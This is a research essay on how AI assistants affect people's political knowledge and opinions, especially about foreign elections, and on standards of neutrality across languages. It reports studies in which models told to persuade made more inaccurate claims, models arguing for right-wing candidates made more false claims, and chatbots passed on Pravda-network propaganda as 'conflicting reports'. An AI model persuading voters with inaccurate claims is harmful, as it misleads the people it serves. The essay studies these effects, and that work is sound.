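Nearly all published experiments on what people learn from assistants or believe after using them are about politics in the participants' own country. They give some idea of how an assistant might affect the teacher in Ankara and the shopkeeper in Delhi, but none included people like them.

### Learning compared with a search engine

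*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports the main trial on knowledge, run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks. In the trial, 1,147 UK residents rated how far they agreed with 16 statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy on a seven-point scale. Half of the statements were true and half were false. Each participant then researched two of the four issues, picked at random, using either an AI assistant (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model) or an internet search engine, and rated all the statements again.

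On the issues they researched, people came to believe the true statements more and the false ones less. Research widened the gap in belief between true and false statements by 0.26 on the statistical model's scale, or very roughly 0.4 points on the seven-point scale. The gain was almost the same whether people used an assistant or search. The assistant's estimated advantage was 0.02 on the model's scale, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. Assistant users spent about 18 minutes on their research and search users about 20.

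Luettgau and colleagues conclude that assistants and search engines work equally well, but their interval for the difference is too wide to establish that. They had decided in advance to treat differences of up to 0.05 as negligible, and the interval extends beyond that in both directions. Given a gain of 0.26, people may have learned anywhere from about a third less to half more from assistants than from search engines. The trial does make it unlikely that these assistants left people worse informed on average.

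In two American experiments in *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey had people learn about crime rates and vaccine safety with ChatGPT, with Google or without help. ChatGPT users learned more than people without help and about as much as Google users.

Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026), in *Search or Chat?*, expected chatbot users to learn less, partly because people in earlier experiments with 10,462 participants had gained shallower knowledge from language models than from web searches. They gave 194 people a search engine or a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini and asked them to look into a familiar debate, such as whether students should wear uniforms. They counted the new arguments each person could list and graded the person's reasoning. Neither measure differed significantly between the tools, although a study of this size could easily miss a small difference.

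All of these comparisons favor the search engine in one respect, because British and American participants searching in English for information on domestic issues or general debates find plenty of good pages. The teacher in Ankara would find less about Brazil by searching, which could give the assistant an advantage, but assistants are also less reliable on elections that get little coverage. Nobody has tested which effect matters more.

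### Learning about an election

For *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher recruited 1,463 Californians in October 2024, during the election campaign, and assigned each to one of three state ballot measures, on the minimum wage, rent control, and penalties for drug and theft offenses. Half the participants got the state's official voter guide online. The other half got a chatbot, built on GPT-4o mini, that answered from the same guide. Since both groups had the same source, any difference between them came from the format.

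The chatbot made people 18% more accurate and 10% faster on questions whose answers lay deep in the guide. It made no difference to accuracy on basic questions, which the opening of the guide answered. Chatbot users were about half as likely to feel very sure of a wrong answer. People who initially knew less came to see getting informed as less demanding, but only if the researchers had told them how well they had done with the chatbot's help. The chatbot had no clear effect on whether or how people said they had voted.

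*Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* (2025) tested a chatbot designed to give balanced information about parties' positions. The chatbot increased people's knowledge of those positions but did not change how they rated the parties.

It's less clear who gains most. The simulation of advice to German voters found the largest gains among the people least interested in politics. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), a test of another voting advice chatbot, daily users of AI chatbots had 2.4 times the odds of reporting a greater gain in knowledge, compared with people who rarely or never used one. Participants judged their own gains, and no quiz checked them. Jaidka and Furniturewala, in *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News*, conclude that searching through a chatbot can widen gender gaps in political knowledge. If the people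 who benefit are mostly those already used to AI, an assistant could narrow the gap between Turkey and India while widening gaps within each country.

### What is left a week later

A week after the first California survey, Ash and colleagues gave participants a similar quiz without the guide or the chatbot. The two groups scored the same on average. People who had consulted the chatbot more often during the week did better, but they chose how often to use it and may have been more interested.

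Only one of these experiments covered several countries, and it also found that the advantage disappeared. Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, showed people in the United States, India and Singapore real photographs with false captions. For example, a photo of a 2020 Amish parade was paired with the false claim that over 200,000 Amish voters had registered to vote for Trump in Pennsylvania in 2024. The researchers randomly assigned participants in each country to receive no correction, links to sources, a written explanation, or a conversation about the claim with a chatbot that asked questions before giving its verdict.

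Immediately afterwards, the chatbot group was better than the uncorrected group at telling true claims from false ones, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The links and the written explanation did not significantly change this ability, although all three kinds of correction made people less willing to share false claims. A week later, without help, no group did significantly better than the uncorrected one. The chatbot group's performance had declined the most, and in India this was also true for claims it had never discussed.

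Jaidka and colleagues suspect that people came to trust the chatbot's verdict without learning how to check a claim themselves. The evidence is weak, because the chatbot group's decline across the three countries was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.09). The pattern did not differ reliably between countries, though each national sample was too small for a firm conclusion.

An experiment with 894 people in the United States and India conflicts with the California result on confidence. People who got political information from a chatbot felt more confident than people who read the same information as a list, but were worse at telling true claims from false ones. Corrections in other formats can last longer. Fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain still had a measurable effect two weeks later.

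How much forgetting matters depends on why someone asked. A Brazilian in Osaka who asks an assistant the day before voting needs to remember the facts for only one day. But a shopkeeper who forgets each answer within a week will change their general idea of Brazilian politics little, unless they keep asking.

### Assistants that argue for a candidate

Persuasion experiments test whether a conversation changes what people think of a candidate or policy, regardless of what they learn from it. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues ran such experiments around national elections in three countries and published the results in *Nature* in December 2025. All participants considered an election in their own country.

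According to the journal's press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), 2,306 US citizens took part in an experiment before the 2024 American election. They stated how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, then chatted with a model that argued for one of the two. In 2025 the researchers ran similar experiments about Mark Carney and Pierre Poilievre in Canada, and about Rafał Trzaskowski and Karol Nawrocki in Poland. Scientific American reports about 1,500 participants in Canada and 2,100 in Poland.

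*AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary by Vargiu and Nai (2025), reports that in the United States, three rounds of messages with a chatbot moved people about two or three points on a 0-to-100 scale toward the candidate it argued for. About a third of the shift remained a month later. Conversations about policy were more persuasive than conversations about personality.

Chatbots had a larger effect on people who had opposed the candidate the chatbot favored. Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports a shift of almost four points toward Harris among Trump supporters and up to ten points among opposition supporters in Canada and Poland.

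The researchers told the models to stick to the facts, and most of the models' claims were accurate. But in all three countries, models arguing for right-wing candidates made more false claims than those arguing for their opponents. Someone who relied on such a model would therefore get a less reliable case for the right-wing candidate than for the opponent.

### What makes an assistant persuasive

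*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, examined what makes some conversations more persuasive than others. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. The 707 issues were split between left-wing and right-wing positions. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

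The average effect was 9.4 points. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message the same model wrote. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

Facts worked better than psychological techniques. Models told to provide facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. Training a model specifically to persuade had a larger effect and brought a small open model up to the level of a much larger commercial one.

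The more persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. The table shows the percentage of a model's claims that the researchers' automated fact-checker rated accurate.

| Model | Other instructions | Told to use facts and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 78% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 82% | 72% |

Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that an AI using the most persuasive combination of methods would move people by 15.9 points, and those who disagreed at first by 26.5 points. It would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation. Almost 30% of these, or six to seven claims, would be inaccurate, compared with about one inaccurate claim in an average conversation.

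The inaccurate claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became even less accurate but no more persuasive. After accounting for the total number of claims, they found no sign that false claims persuaded better than true ones. A model that has to produce many facts quickly probably runs out of good ones. This could happen sooner with a foreign candidate, about whom it has less information, although the experiment included no candidates because the researchers had removed topics that named individual people.

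### Whether ordinary answers persuade

Most people who ask about an election abroad are using a model that hasn't been told to persuade them. The persuasion experiments gave models that instruction and paid people to have the conversation, and in the *Nature* study participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. A field experiment mentioned earlier, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, suggests that effects are much smaller in everyday use.

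Luettgau and colleagues addressed this difference in a second experiment with 1,711 people. They told GPT-4o either to argue for one side or to agree with whatever the user already believed. Neither version changed people's beliefs more than ordinary GPT-4o did. This seems to contradict Hackenburg and colleagues' much larger study, but that study compared a persuasive conversation with none at all, while Luettgau and colleagues compared a persuasive assistant with an ordinary one in a task where people were researching an issue. Part of the effect in the larger study may come simply from reading a lot of information.

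In Luettgau's first experiment, doing research moved people's opinions toward progressive positions by about the same amount whether they used an assistant or a search engine. A neutral request can therefore change opinions if the information it brings up favors one side. An assistant that finds mostly one camp's press coverage of a Brazilian election might work a little like a persuasive one, because it supplies many facts for one side. No experiment has tested this, but the balanced chatbot left party ratings unchanged, which suggests that the selection of facts matters more than the format.

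The evidence is mixed on whether suspicion of an assistant protects people from being persuaded by it. In *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), researchers introduced the same kind of assistant as the product of either an American or a Chinese company, and its persuasiveness did not depend on the label. By contrast, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT persuades people less when they think it is politically biased.

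Someone who doesn't know the parties may not notice a bias, but a general warning could still help. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a brief warning before a conversation made people harder to persuade.

### Why foreign candidates may be different

People usually know less about foreign candidates than about their own, so a single answer could have more influence. A simple model of learning shows why. Suppose people form an opinion by averaging what they already know with what they have just read, and give each a weight:

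new opinion = (w × old opinion + v × opinion the answer suggests) / (w + v)

A person's new rating of a candidate can be modeled as a weighted average of their old rating and the rating an assistant's answer suggests, with the old rating counting for more when the person already knows more. In an invented example, a voter in São Paulo and a shopkeeper in Delhi both rate a Brazilian candidate at 50 out of 100 and read an answer that suggests 80. Both give the answer a weight of 2. The voter has followed the candidate for years and gives the old rating a weight of 20, so the new rating is (20 × 50 + 2 × 80) / 22, or about 53. The shopkeeper has seen one headline and gives the old rating a weight of 1, so the new rating is (1 × 50 + 2 × 80) / 3, or 70. The same answer moves the voter by about three points and the shopkeeper by 20.

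One result in the *Nature* study fits this reasoning. Lin and colleagues also tested persuasion on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, and Vargiu and Nai report shifts of more than ten points, compared with two or three for Harris and Trump. Voters had probably thought far less about psychedelics than about the presidential candidates. But a ballot measure differs from a candidate in other ways. For example, people may have no party loyalty at stake. This experiment was also among the smaller ones.

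The larger effect on opponents, however, doesn't support the idea. On a 100-point scale, an opponent who rates a candidate at 10 can move up 90 points, while a supporter at 90 can move up only 10. Opponents in a polarized country also tend to have firm opinions, so if anything their movement shows that firm opinions can shift.

Effects may also be weaker because readers with no stake in a foreign election may pay little attention to the answer. They also have little background to connect it to, which is one of the reasons Tichenor and colleagues gave in the 1970s for unequal learning. A large immediate shift could therefore disappear quickly. No published experiment seems to have measured whether foreign candidates' ratings move more than domestic ones, so that expectation is an inference.

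### From answer to belief

Several things have to happen before an assistant can change what people in a country know and believe about a foreign election. The table compares the evidence on each.

| Step | Own country's politics | Elections abroad |
|---|---|---|
| People ask an assistant | Established for a minority | Unknown, because surveys don't count these questions |
| They learn facts from the answer | Established in short experiments, with gains similar to a search engine's | Assumed |
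| They remember what they learned | Doubtful, since advantages over other sources vanished within a week | Untested |
| Their opinions change | Established for assistants told to persuade, uncertain for ordinary answers | Inferred, possibly stronger |
| The gap between two countries changes | Does not apply | Untested |

Some people appear to raise foreign affairs with AI assistants. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* analyzed political conversations with AI and found that they covered war and diplomacy as well as taxes, courts and public services. Most of these exchanges were practical, and 89.5% of what users typed about politics involved looking for information, writing or dealing with documents. People who ask for practical help, such as with a tax form, may not ask about foreign elections.

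### An experiment that would measure the gap

No published experiment seems to have compared what people in different countries know about the same foreign election, with and without an assistant. Jaidka and colleagues came closest, but some of the claims their participants judged differed by country, and no one foreign election was covered in all three samples. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, which reports a UK trial, suggests that future studies cover several countries and long-term effects.

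Such an experiment could ask people in Turkey and India about Brazil's next presidential election. In each country, researchers would randomly assign participants to use an assistant, a search engine or no help. Everyone would answer the same questions about the candidates, parties and voting rules, in Turkish or Hindi. The questions would need careful translation and a trial run in both languages, because a harder Hindi version would make Hindi speakers appear to know less. Participants using the assistant would write their own questions to it, because their mistakes and choice of words affect the answers.

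The effect on the gap is a difference between two differences:

effect on the gap = (Turkey with assistant − India with assistant) − (Turkey without − India without)

Each term is the average score of one group. If Turkish participants know more to begin with, a negative result means that the assistant narrowed the gap, as long as Indian participants don't overtake them. Comparing the assistant with the search engine in the same way would show whether the assistant does anything that searching would not.

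This comparison needs many people. The chatbot's immediate gain in Jaidka's study was about a tenth of a standard deviation. To have the customary 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size in a single country, a study would need about 1,600 people in each of two groups. Detecting a change of that size in the gap between two countries would take about 3,100 people in each of four groups, or roughly 12,500 in all, before adding a search group. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited far more than that, but all of them were English-speaking adults in Britain. An online panel in India might miss many of the people who read only Hindi, the group most important to include.

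A second quiz several weeks later, without any help, would measure what people remember. It should also ask how they rate the candidates and what they think the election was about, since two groups may score the same on facts but believe different accounts of the campaign. Researchers would have to save every answer the assistant gave, along with the model version, date and location, to tell whether a wrong belief came from the assistant or from the reader.

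An experiment that assigns people to use the assistant can't show whether they would have asked on their own. To test that, the researchers could give another group free access for a few weeks and let its members choose whether to use it. If that group learned much less than the group assigned to use the assistant, the obstacle would be that people don't ask. Repeating the whole experiment with an election that gets little coverage abroad, such as a Brazilian governor's race, would show whether any gains depend on how well known the election is.

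## What even-handedness across languages could mean

An experiment could show that an assistant narrowed the knowledge gap between Turkey and India, but not that its answers treated Brazil's parties fairly. Researchers would first have to decide what fairness requires when people ask in different languages, because an answer can meet one standard and fail another. They could expect an assistant to give the same substance in every language, or to give answers that differ in content but are equally good. They could also expect it to balance its answers against the party spectrum of a particular country, or to tell users where accounts of an election differ.

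### Whether neutrality is possible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no AI system can avoid favoring some political viewpoints over others. They write that every answer on a political subject takes some position, and that even a commitment to neutrality promotes particular values, such as tolerance and civility. Taking moderate positions doesn't solve the problem, because moderates have political views too, and staying silent tends to benefit whichever side is already stronger. There are also technical obstacles, since people choose and rate the text that models learn from, and a model that is balanced on average can still give a slanted answer to any one user.

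Fisher and colleagues still want developers to try. They borrow from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality "can be a matter of degree" and describe eight ways to approximate it, each with a drawback. One way is to refuse to answer. Presenting every reasonable viewpoint is more useful, but it makes answers long, and someone has to decide which viewpoints are reasonable. Under "uniform neutrality", an assistant answers everyone in the same way, whatever it knows about them, so it ignores what a particular person needs. Under "output transparency", it may take a side but labels the answer as slanted. Users can then judge for themselves, but the answer is still slanted.

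In a test of four models on American political questions, GPT-4o presented several viewpoints in 99.3% of its answers to questions of political opinion, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side without saying so in about 21%. These results suggest that a model can at least avoid open partisanship, although GPT-4o also classified the answers, including its own, and all four models are now old.

Political philosophers have long argued about whether a state can be neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life. Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality*, distinguishes between neutral intentions, neutral effects and neutral treatment. Neutral intentions are not enough, because a government might give one church special privileges only to strengthen the state's authority, without meaning to endorse that church's beliefs, and many people would still call the policy biased. Neutral effects are too demanding a standard.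 *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) reports that the liberal philosopher John Rawls thought them impossible, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, even defenders of state neutrality generally set them aside. Patten therefore proposes neutrality of treatment, which requires a policy to help or hinder rival ideas of the good life equally.

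The same reasoning applies to assistants. A company may not want to favor any Brazilian party and still offer an assistant whose answers favor one. Neutral effects would require that no party ever lose support when people read about it. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, point out that an assistant that never changed anyone's mind would have to hide the facts most likely to change minds. Neutral treatment is also easier to check, since outsiders can compare answers but can't see a company's intentions.

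Patten also replies to the claim that neutrality is incoherent because it rests on values. People often stay neutral for reasons that are not neutral. In one of Patten's examples, the United States stays out of a dispute between Denmark and Norway to keep its friendship with Sweden. Similarly, a company can treat parties alike because it believes people should make up their own minds about elections. Fisher and colleagues mention a similar view, that one form of neutrality may be possible for people who accept the values behind it. On Patten's account, neutrality can give way to stronger reasons, and it doesn't extend to people who would deny others the same freedom.

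Other philosophers think neutrality of treatment has the same weaknesses that Patten finds in the alternatives. Patten's 2012 argument is also about states, which can force people to obey, and a company has more freedom to take sides. But the argument shows that "neutrality is impossible" doesn't settle much, because developers still have to decide what counts as treating parties equally.

### A party that looks different from abroad

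In an invented example, Brazil's Renewal Party won 20% of the vote at the last election, has had ministers in two governments and now leads the polls with 33%. It wants lower taxes, longer prison sentences and soldiers patrolling the cities. After losing a race for governor, its leader told supporters not to accept the result, and a court fined the leader for the speech. The party says the court took the words out of context. Most Brazilian newspapers call the party conservative, while most European and American ones call it extremist.

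The teacher in Ankara asks in Turkish whether the Renewal Party is extremist. The shopkeeper in Delhi asks the same question in Hindi, and a Brazilian voter living in Osaka asks it in Portuguese. An assistant that relies on the sources it finds in each language might tell the voter that the party is conservative and the teacher that it is extremist. It might find too little in Hindi to give the shopkeeper a useful answer.

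### The same substance in every language

Under this standard, an assistant's answers to the same question make the same claims in every language, with the same emphasis and the same omissions. Researchers can test this by translating the answers into one language and comparing them claim by claim.

The teacher, the shopkeeper and the voter would all get the same account of the Renewal Party, but the standard doesn't determine which account. If the assistant follows the European and American press, it will tell a Brazilian that the most popular party in Brazil is extremist. If it follows the Brazilian press, readers in Ankara and Delhi may never learn why the party worries people abroad.

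The main argument for this standard is that the language people speak shouldn't decide what they learn about an election. Under it, a government that fills its own language with official text could no longer influence the answers in that language alone. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) treats cross-language consistency as a sign of a robust model, which should not change its position on a subjective cultural topic just because the conversation is in a different language.

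The same paper warns against confusing consistency with accuracy. A model that invents the same false answer in every language is perfectly consistent. A model can also be right on 60% of questions in Turkish and 60% in Hindi but fail on completely different ones in each. Only 20% of the questions would then get a correct answer in both languages, even though the two accuracy scores would be identical.

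Giving the same answer in every language doesn't guarantee balance, because every answer could have the same slant. Defenders of consistency can reply that a company could correct one account more easily than fifty, and that critics in every country would be checking the same text. This is reasonable, but it assumes that a complaint from a small country would get as much attention as one from the United States.

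It's also not always clear what would count as the same substance in two languages. Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI*, discuss an experiment about someone who has never skied but has learned about it from textbooks and videos. In the experiment, 68% of the Japanese speakers judged that this person knows how to ski, compared with 19% of the English speakers. When the person had instead gained the ability to sing well by artificial means, without any training, 79% of the English speakers judged that the person knows how to do it, compared with 17% of the Japanese speakers. Mizumoto and colleagues conclude that a correct translation can turn a true sentence into a false one, because the two languages divide up the concept differently.

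They then tested assistants on such cases between June and September 2024. ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus mostly gave the same answer in both languages, while Microsoft's Copilot usually agreed with the speakers of each language. Copilot and ChatGPT-4o used the same underlying model, so the researchers think the difference comes from the companies' further training. A handful of cases in two languages is weak evidence at best, but it suggests that developers were already choosing between giving the same answer in every language and agreeing with each language's speakers, perhaps without meaning to.

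Political labels have the same problem. In American English "liberal" usually means left of center, while in Brazil and much of Europe it suggests a belief in free markets. Turkey has a long-established Nationalist Movement Party, so "nationalist" may sound less like a criticism in Turkish than in English. To give all three users the same substance, an assistant would do better to describe what the Renewal Party proposes than to translate a label.

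### Equal quality with different content

Under this standard, answers in different languages can say different things as long as they are equally good. Quality has at least four parts: how many of the claims are true, how many of the important facts the answer includes, how recent its information is, and how often the assistant refuses to answer. Researchers would measure each part separately in every language, because an assistant can do well on one and badly on another. For example, it may refuse most questions in Hindi but be very accurate on the few it does answer.

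*Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) states the basic principle that switching languages shouldn't affect the quality of the advice people get. It also finds that models draw on different cultural background depending on the language of the question, so users may get different answers even when those answers are equally good.

Some of these differences are useful. The Renewal Party lost a race for governor in Brazil. Turkey's central government appoints governors, so the Turkish answer has to explain that Brazilians elect theirs to head state governments. India also has appointed governors, but an elected chief minister runs each state, so the Hindi answer can compare a Brazilian governor to a chief minister. The Portuguese answer can leave all this out and explain the party's proposals in more detail. If all three users had to get identical text, at least two would get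 a worse explanation.

Professionals disagree about the same question in medicine. In *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States whether a medical answer should be the same in every language or reflect the medical approaches of its speakers' culture. On average across the three countries, 61% of language-technology researchers and 54% of medical professionals chose the same answer in every language, compared with 19% of anthropologists. Among medical professionals, 65% of the Germans preferred consistency, compared with 43% of the Americans.

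The survey forced a choice between two options, although a doctor may well want the same drug dose with a different explanation. Bui and colleagues also found no study that tested which approach serves patients better. The case for adapting the content is probably weaker in politics, which has no equivalent of local diet or climate changing how a patient responds to a drug. But the case for adapting the explanation is at least as strong as in medicine.

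Adapting answers to the user's language is also risky because language is a poor guide to where people are and what they need. Bui and colleagues point out that a question in Spanish may come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Mexico or a patient in Buenos Aires. A Turkish speaker who grew up in Berlin may know more about German state elections than about Turkish governors. An assistant could ask users what they need, or explain a political office in one sentence that works for everybody.

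The most serious objection to local adjustment is that it can reproduce censorship. Suppose the government of a fourth country is friendly with the Renewal Party's leader and keeps the court case out of the newspapers. An assistant that adapts to that country's press could write an accurate, up-to-date answer that never mentions the fine. To catch the omission, researchers would need to check answers in every language against the same list of important facts, including facts that the press in that language has not reported.

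Such a list makes the equal-quality standard much more demanding and brings back part of the same-substance standard. Someone would also have to write it. Brazilian journalists from rival newspapers could agree on most entries, such as vote shares and main proposals, but might argue over whether to include the speech. Assistants would still be free to explain the facts differently to different readers.

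A standard of equal quality across languages also needs a minimum. Otherwise, a company could meet the standard by making its English answers as poor as its Hindi ones, which would help nobody. An answer with the wrong voting deadline is useless even if it is the same in every language.

### Balance against a party spectrum

Balance requires a reference point. An assistant could compare the Renewal Party with other parties in Brazil, with parties in the asker's country, or with parties worldwide on a single scale. Whether the party counts as extremist can depend on which comparison the assistant uses.

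Compared with Brazil's other parties, the Renewal Party is a large conservative party to the right of its main rivals. If an assistant instead compares it with parties in the asker's own country, it may look ordinary where a big party also wants soldiers on the streets, and extreme where none does. The teacher and the shopkeeper could then get opposite verdicts on the same party, which conflicts with giving everyone the same substance. Comparing the party with its Brazilian rivals avoids this conflict because Brazil's party spectrum is the same whoever asks.

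A global scale would help users who don't know what "conservative" means in Brazil, but its designers would have to choose where the center lies. Stray and colleagues found that a single axis fits poorly even within one country. Americans' positions on labor unions and the death penalty were only weakly related to the general liberal-conservative divide. A party that wants both lower taxes and a larger role for the army could be hard to place on one line that also has to fit parties in Turkey and India.

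The subject country's own political spectrum therefore seems the best starting point for most elections. It tells users who the rivals are and what separates them, which is what a voter there would want to know. Its weakness is that it can make extreme positions look normal. If all the large parties in a country want to take the vote away from a minority, the party in the middle will want that too. Patten's limit on neutrality helps here, since nobody owes equal treatment to a plan that denies other people a say. An assistant can still report the plan accurately and explain its supporters' reasons, but it doesn't have to present the plan as one reasonable option among several.

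Stray and colleagues propose letting people on each side judge the answers. They call an answer neutral if both sides approve of it equally and no other answer would please one side more without pleasing the other less. If s₁ and s₂ are the two sides' average approval on a scale from 0 to 1, the neutral answer is the one with the smallest difference,

|s₁ − s₂|,

among the answers that meet the second condition. Without this condition, a refusal that annoyed everyone equally would count as perfectly neutral.

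They tested the definition on US political issues, not foreign elections. They asked 7,434 US participants for their positions on issues such as abortion and gun control and had them rate answers from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-5.4 also wrote some answers that argued for one side and some balanced answers with a short paragraph for each side. The table shows average approval across 20 issues.

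| Type of answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4, no special instructions | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.01 |

The balanced answer came closest to the definition on 60% of the issues, and each side approved of it almost as much as of an answer that took its own side. So people who disagree about a policy can often agree on how an assistant should describe it. There were exceptions, such as abortion, where the conservative side's approval was 26 points lower for the balanced answer than for the one-sided answer it preferred. People with strong views also tend to see fair coverage as biased against them, which psychologists call the hostile media effect, so an answer probably can't win full approval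 from both sides.

For a foreign election, the method doesn't specify whose approval should count. Brazilian supporters and opponents of the Renewal Party could rate a translation of the Turkish answer, which would measure balance against Brazil's divisions. Turkish raters would be easier to recruit and could judge whether the answer is clear, but few would have a stake in the party, so they might not divide into opposing sides. The researchers expect their definition to work in any country or language but have tested it only in the United States.

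### How much space each party should get

Treating parties equally doesn't have to mean giving them equal space. Damião and colleagues, who compared party mentions with polls and past results, ask whether small and new parties should get as much attention as large ones, or whether attention should follow seats in parliament, which would preserve the status quo. The table shows how different rules would divide a 600-word answer among the parties in the invented Brazilian election.

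| Party | Last vote | Polls | Equal space | By last vote | By polls | 60 words each, rest by polls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor | 40% | 30% | 120 words | 240 words | 180 words | 150 words |
| Center | 30% | 27% | 120 words | 180 words | 162 words | 141 words |
| Renewal | 20% | 33% | 120 words | 120 words | 198 words | 159 words |
| Green | 8% | 7% | 120 words | 48 words | 42 words | 81 words |
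| Pensioners | 2% | 3% | 120 words | 12 words | 18 words | 69 words |

Equal space gives the Pensioners' Party as much room as Labor. Brazilians would know it can't win, but the shopkeeper in Delhi might not. Weighting by the last vote gives the Renewal Party half as much space as Labor, even though Renewal now leads the polls. It also leaves the Pensioners' Party 12 words, too few to describe any program. Polls are more current, but they can be wrong, and giving more space to whoever is ahead may help that party stay ahead. The rule in the last column guarantees every party a short description and divides the remaining 300 words in proportion to support.

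The right rule also depends on the question. A user who asks which parties are running needs a complete list, while one who asks who might govern needs to hear mostly about the leading parties. In a run-off between two candidates, equal space is the obvious choice. Stating each party's support would take only a few words and would remove much of the risk that equal space misleads people.

Weighting coverage by vote share fails where the official result is in doubt. Belarus's official result in 2020 was 80% for Lukashenko and 10% for Tikhanovskaya, so an assistant that followed it would give the president eight times as much space as the main challenger. Independent polls are often unavailable in such countries. Most rules for dividing attention between parties assume a democracy, as do the standards for news diversity that Kravets discusses.

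A check of balance would have to test whether the answer describes each party's program, record and controversies by the same criteria, because word counts alone don't measure fairness. If the 159 words on the Renewal Party were all about the court case, for example, its supporters would have good reason to complain.

### Telling users where accounts diverge

Under the disclosure standard, the assistant names its sources, says who controls them if that matters, and notes where accounts in other languages or countries differ on the point in question. This is close to what Fisher and colleagues call output transparency, but the assistant labels disagreements between sources as well as its own slant.

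All three users would learn that most Brazilian newspapers call the Renewal Party conservative, while most European and American ones call it extremist, mainly because of the leader's speech. They would also read that a court fined the leader and that the party disputes the court's reading. In Turkish, the assistant might add that its answer relies on Brazilian and British reports because it found no Turkish coverage of the case. The teacher could then decide whether the word "extremist" fits.

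Disclosure is the only one of the four standards that tells users about the choice of sources while they read. It also suits cases where no neutral account exists. But it gives users more work. Most people who get news from assistants don't click through to the sources, and they may also skip a list of diverging accounts. In the American study, participants praised balanced answers for their fairness, but were less likely to praise them for clarity than they were ordinary answers. Fisher and colleagues caution that a warning label may not protect people, since biased models can influence users who know about the bias.

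A short disclosure could reduce the burden. For the Renewal Party, one sentence giving the two descriptions and the reason they differ would be enough, and users could ask for more. The assistant can leave out disagreements that don't affect the question. Fisher and colleagues also propose a "political nutrition label" for a whole system, which would describe its known leanings separately for each country and language. A journalist or regulator might read such a label more often than the shopkeeper would.

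Disclosure can also mislead by making a weak account look strong. Anyone who publishes enough false reports about a vote can create a disagreement for the assistant to disclose. In 2025, some chatbots presented claims from the Pravda network as one side of "conflicting reports". So the assistant also has to say how good the evidence is on each side. Peters and colleagues found that models often fail to do this when their sources are vague or contradict each other.

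An assistant would also have to find the disagreement. If it searched only in Turkish, it could honestly report that its sources agree. Meeting this standard requires searching in the subject country's language and often in a third language, which makes answers slower and more expensive.

### Disputed values and disputed facts

The question about the Renewal Party mixes facts (its vote share, its proposals and the court's fine) with a judgment. Whether these facts make it extremist depends on what people think a party may do in a democracy. For this reason, Stray and colleagues limited their definition to disputes over values. They asked about support for carbon taxes, for example, but not about whether the climate is changing.

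A rule that gives both sides equal weight makes sense for the tax example but not for the climate one. Fisher and colleagues add that the quality of information may differ between political viewpoints, so an assistant that treats both sides equally may have to include worse information from one of them. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit of two online encyclopedias, used a definition of neutrality inspired by Wikipedia's rule. Under this definition, a neutral article presents significant viewpoints in proportion, keeps facts apart from opinions, and avoids exaggerating fringe views or stating seriously contested claims as facts.

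The facts in an answer should not vary by language. Most apparent exceptions disappear once the answer names the place. "Brazil's next election" has the same date in every language. Osteoporosis guidelines in the United States and in German-speaking countries recommend different tools for estimating fracture risk, as Bui and colleagues describe, but a German and an American can both learn what each guideline recommends. Likewise, if a government bans a party as extremist, an answer in any language can report that this government banned it without adopting the label.

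The harder cases are facts that powerful people deny. If "seriously contested" means that someone important disagrees, a government can turn any fact into an opinion by denying it. If there is a recording of the speech, a Turkish answer about the Renewal Party can say that the speech happened, whatever the party says about its meaning. In Belarus, officials did announce that Lukashenko won 80% of the vote, but it is their claim that 80% of voters chose him. An answer in any language that leaves out this difference repeats the government's version.

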